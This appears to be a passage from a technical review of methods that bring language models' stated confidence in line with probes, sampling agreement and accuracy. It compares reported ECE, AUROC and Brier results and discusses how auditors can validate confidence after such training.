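The product of averages reveals little about individual answers. If a model is overconfident by 35 points on average, subtracting 35 points from every stated confidence improves the score without a probe. The covariance is positive when the gap tends to be larger on the answers the model overstates most, and only the covariance helps correct the confidence stated for a particular answer, such as the chemist's. To tell the two apart, the auditor can shuffle the readings among the questions and repeat the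 correction. If the shuffled readings improve the score just as much, the auditor has learned only that the model is overconfident on average.

An auditor can adjust the stated confidence figures after the model has written them, as label-free projection does, or change the model's hidden states while it writes. Miao and Ungar used the second approach to steer stated confidence towards a probe's estimates, which cut its expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of four to seven. Most other methods retrain the model to state better figures itself.

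### SECL: training on P(True) during use

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, adjust a model's weights while it answers a stream of questions. Their method, SECL, works as follows:

1. Track the entropy of the model's output. When it changes enough to suggest a new kind of question, start a burst of 50 questions with correction switched on.
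2. Have the model give an answer and a confidence digit from 0 to 9, and average over the probabilities of the digits to get s.
3. Compute P(True) for the answer and for several alternatives, then divide the answer's share by the total to get c. This offsets the model's tendency to call any answer true.
4. Set a target of s + 0.5 × (c − s), counting c − s as at most 0.15 in either direction.
5. If s and c are more than one bin apart, on a scale of ten bins, adjust a small set of added weights to move s towards the target. Keep the adjustment for later questions.

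The reading always comes from the original model, without the added weights. Its formula is

c = P(True for the answer)^(1/τ) / Σ P(True for each candidate)^(1/τ)

where τ is a temperature. This version is from the paper's appendix. The main text has a different formula, but with four alternatives and a τ of 0.7 its result could never exceed 0.51, so Hedna and colleagues probably ran the appendix version.

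Suppose the chemist's model gives P(True) values of 0.70 for compound A and 0.60 for compound B. With a τ of 1, c is 0.70 / 1.30, or 0.54. The stated confidence of 0.95 is 41 points higher, but the limit reduces this gap to 15 points, so the target is 0.875.

Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions about maths, academic subjects, science and common misconceptions. The last column shows the Brier score when the confidence for every answer is set to the model's overall accuracy.

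| Model | ECE before, after | AUROC before, after | Brier before, after | Brier, constant figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170, 0.050 | 0.510, 0.587 | 0.292, 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225, 0.083 | 0.684, 0.643 | 0.258, 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256, 0.056 | 0.558, 0.548 | 0.314, 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251, 0.110 | 0.600, 0.521 | 0.275, 0.251 | 0.223 |

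Calibration improved in all four models, but discrimination improved in only one. On Gemma and Phi, the corrected figures had a worse Brier score than giving every answer the same confidence. The P(True) reading had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.72, so it helped pick out wrong answers, but training transferred little of that ability to the corrected figures. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) raises this problem for calibration methods in general, and proposes intervening only when a probe flags an answer as probably confident and wrong.

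The gains also depended on the stream. With the question sets in reverse order, Llama 3.1-8B's ECE fell only to 0.189 and its Brier score got worse. On a stream of 4,000 questions, Phi's ECE rose from 0.192 to 0.259.

SECL's updates use no labels, but Hedna and colleagues needed correct answers to set it up. For each model, they used the τ that gave the reading the lowest ECE. For Llama 3.2-3B, the reading's ECE was 0.065 at the chosen τ of 0.7 but 0.169 at 1.5, which is about the same as the ECE of its stated confidence. They also chose models whose readings were better calibrated than their stated confidence. An auditor without labels couldn't have known that Qwen2.5-3B's reading was worse calibrated than its stated confidence at every τ they tried.

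When the researchers replaced P(True) with agreement among ten samples, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432. They attribute the increase to overconfidence in the agreement scores, but before training those scores had an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.728, both better than those of stated confidence. Correcting stated confidence can therefore fail even when the internal reading is informative.

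### Teaching a reasoning model to state a probe's estimate

Users who see only a model's text can't run a probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore trains reasoning models to state the probe's estimates themselves:

1. Train a probe on graded answers to 10,000 trivia questions, using the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer.
2. Sample 20 responses to each training question and score each one with the probe.
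3. Replace the confidence in each response with the probe's score, including any figure in the reasoning. Discard responses whose wording no longer fits, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
4. Fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the rewritten responses.

In one response, Qwen3-14B said with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the rewritten response still names York, but with 66% confidence.

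The method uses labels in the first step, where another language model grades the answers against reference answers, and to choose the probe's layer. The fine-tuning needs no further labels.

| Model and questions | ECE before, after | AUROC before, after | Brier before, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, trivia | 0.178, 0.024 | 0.825, 0.928 | 0.184, 0.092 |
| Qwen3-14B, three other sets | 0.542, 0.113 | 0.715, 0.783 | 0.468, 0.147 |
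| Ministral-3-8B, trivia | 0.247, 0.029 | 0.669, 0.887 | 0.263, 0.123 |
| Ministral-3-8B, three other sets | 0.634, 0.140 | 0.636, 0.783 | 0.575, 0.154 |

This is much stronger evidence than SECL's that the gap carried information about errors, because calibration and discrimination both improved, even on question sets the probe wasn't trained on. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same kind of responses without replacing the confidence left its ECE on the other three sets at 0.522, so the replacement caused most of the gain.

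The probe was unnecessary for calibration on familiar questions, though. Rescaling Qwen's original stated confidence with trivia labels gave an ECE of 0.013 on trivia, lower than the retrained model's. But the same rescaling gave an ECE of 0.274 on the other sets, and it couldn't improve the ranking.

The gain in discrimination comes mostly from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. Among different answers to the same question, the probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Replacing each answer's score with the average for its question improved calibration on the other three sets, with ECEs of 0.099 and 0.089. So the retrained model would be little help in choosing between compound A and compound B. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, when the model gave the same wrong answer in every option order, the probe's score still averaged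 0.67.

The model's success rate over repeated attempts estimated its accuracy on each training question better than the probe did, but it was a worse training target. Qwen trained to state this rate had an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* suggests that a model can learn the probe's ranking because that ranking comes from the model's own hidden states, but can only memorize the rest of the variation in its success rate.

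### Predicting the later reading before the model answers

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, improves the internal reading and does not change the stated confidence. Probes usually work better after the model has answered, but waiting for the answer takes more than twice as much computation. Kale uses correctness labels to train a probe on hidden states from after the answer, then records the probe's estimate for each training question. A ridge regression learns to predict that estimate from the hidden state before the answer.

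Kale tested this on five open models. On factual questions, the ECE was 0.161 for an ordinary probe before the answer, 0.133 for the new predictor and 0.104 for the probe after the answer. Discrimination improved too:

| Questions | AUROC, ordinary probe before the answer | AUROC, new predictor | AUROC, probe after the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
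| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The predictor also worked on new question sets within a domain, but did much worse across domains, such as from facts to maths.

Kale reports that a predictor trained on 25 examples beats an ordinary probe trained on 25 labeled ones. But the predictor learns from the estimates of a probe trained on about a thousand labeled answers, so the method needs far more than 25 labels. Like any probe on the prompt, the predictor also can't account for the model's choice of compound.

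### Matching hedges to sampling agreement

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use no correctness labels. They sample ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and compute, for each answer, the share of the other samples that don't contradict it. They turn that share into a hedge, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% or "certain" for above 90%. Another language model works the hedge into the answer, and they fine-tune the original model on these hedged answers.

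In OLMo2 13B, the cMFG faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on new questions from the same source, and to 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets. Prompting the model to hedge had raised it only to between 0.58 and 0.60. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

A model that reported 50% for everything would score about 0.75, so 0.78 is only slightly better. The retrained model does vary its hedges, but it called about a third of its own answers "impossible" because that was the label for agreement of 10% or less. An answer that one sample in ten supports may be doubtful, but "impossible" is too strong a label for it.

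Eikema and colleagues measured whether the hedges matched the model's samples, but not whether they matched the truth, so their experiment can't show that the original gap carried information about errors. They acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong. If all ten samples contain the same mistake, the model learns to state it with certainty.

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) also aims only at faithfulness, by training a model's stated confidence to match its token probabilities. If those probabilities were overconfident, a model that matched them perfectly would still be overconfident.

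In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues combine faithfulness and correctness in one training target for confidence. The target starts from the share of samples that are right. If none are right, it can still be as high as 25% when the wrong answers all agree, and it falls towards zero as they differ more. Reinforcement learning towards this target cut average ECE from 0.254 to 0.064 and raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.673 on six question sets. Both the target and a bonus for right answers use labels, so the gains don't show what could be achieved from the model's samples without an answer key.

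### A failed correction on Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a pre-registered experiment, meaning its author published the plan and the success criteria before collecting the data. The model, Gemma 3 4B, answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training target ranged from 5% confidence when no answers were right to 95% when all ten were. The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers.

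The correction failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan called for stopping the project after such a result.

The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. Before this training, probes on its hidden states had AUROCs of up to 0.837, so the hidden states contained usable information. The failure therefore shows that a model can't learn when to express doubt from examples that contain almost none, and is not evidence that the gap was uninformative.

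After seeing this result, the author removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at chance (0.501). The model now stated only 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave with 5% confidence and 77.1% of those it gave with 95%. Its stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but both levels were about 18 points off. Accuracy was again about 7.5 percentage points lower than before training, so the correction had changed the answers as well as the stated confidence.

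This success needs replication because it came after the planned test and from a single training run on one model. Despite the name "self-consistency", the method also relies on labels. It sets targets by counting right answers, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5% even though they agree perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show that agreement alone would have worked as a target. A follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, instead takes its targets from a probe, which gives continuous values.

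### Why later audits need new evidence

Suppose a developer trains the chemist's model to state the probe's estimates, and the auditor then runs the same probe again. Both figures are now 60%. The training would have produced this match whether or not 60% was accurate. In this invented example, the model is right on only 40% of such questions:

| | Stated confidence | Probe | Accuracy | Gap | Overconfidence |
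| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 40% | 35 points | 55 points |
| After training | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 20 points |

The correction helps the chemist by reducing overconfidence from 55 points to 20. But the remaining 20 points are the probe's error, which the chemist can't detect by comparing the model's stated confidence with the probe's reading.

Suppose that before training, the gap was small in 80% of the question groups where the probe was accurate and in 30% of those where it wasn't. Finding a small gap then multiplied the odds that the probe was accurate by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. If training makes the gap small in 95% of both kinds of group, finding a small gap no longer changes those odds. A large gap is still informative, because it means the training didn't carry over to those questions.

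*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes a model that learned the errors in its training target. One version of Qwen was trained to state sampling agreement instead of the probe's estimates. On 13.4% of the questions, agreement was far below the probe's average score and understated accuracy by 38 points. The retrained model copied this error, so an auditor who checked its reports against sampling agreement would tend to find a match on these questions, even though both were wrong.

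After such training, the auditor needs a reading that wasn't used as a training target. If the model was trained to match a probe, the auditor could use sampling agreement, or the reverse. A new probe fitted to the old probe's labels is a weaker choice, because any grading mistakes or gaps in subject matter are likely to affect both probes. Training also changes the hidden states, so even a probe not used in the training needs recalibrating on labeled answers from the retrained model.

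Different readings of the same network can still be skewed by the same errors in what it learned, so fresh labeled questions are a stronger test. Questions are fresh only if nobody used them to train the probe, choose its layer or temperature, or decide which correction to keep. With SECL, the labels also go out of date, because the weights keep changing as the model answers questions. Hedna and colleagues recommend saving copies of the added weights so that an auditor can test the version that gave a particular answer.
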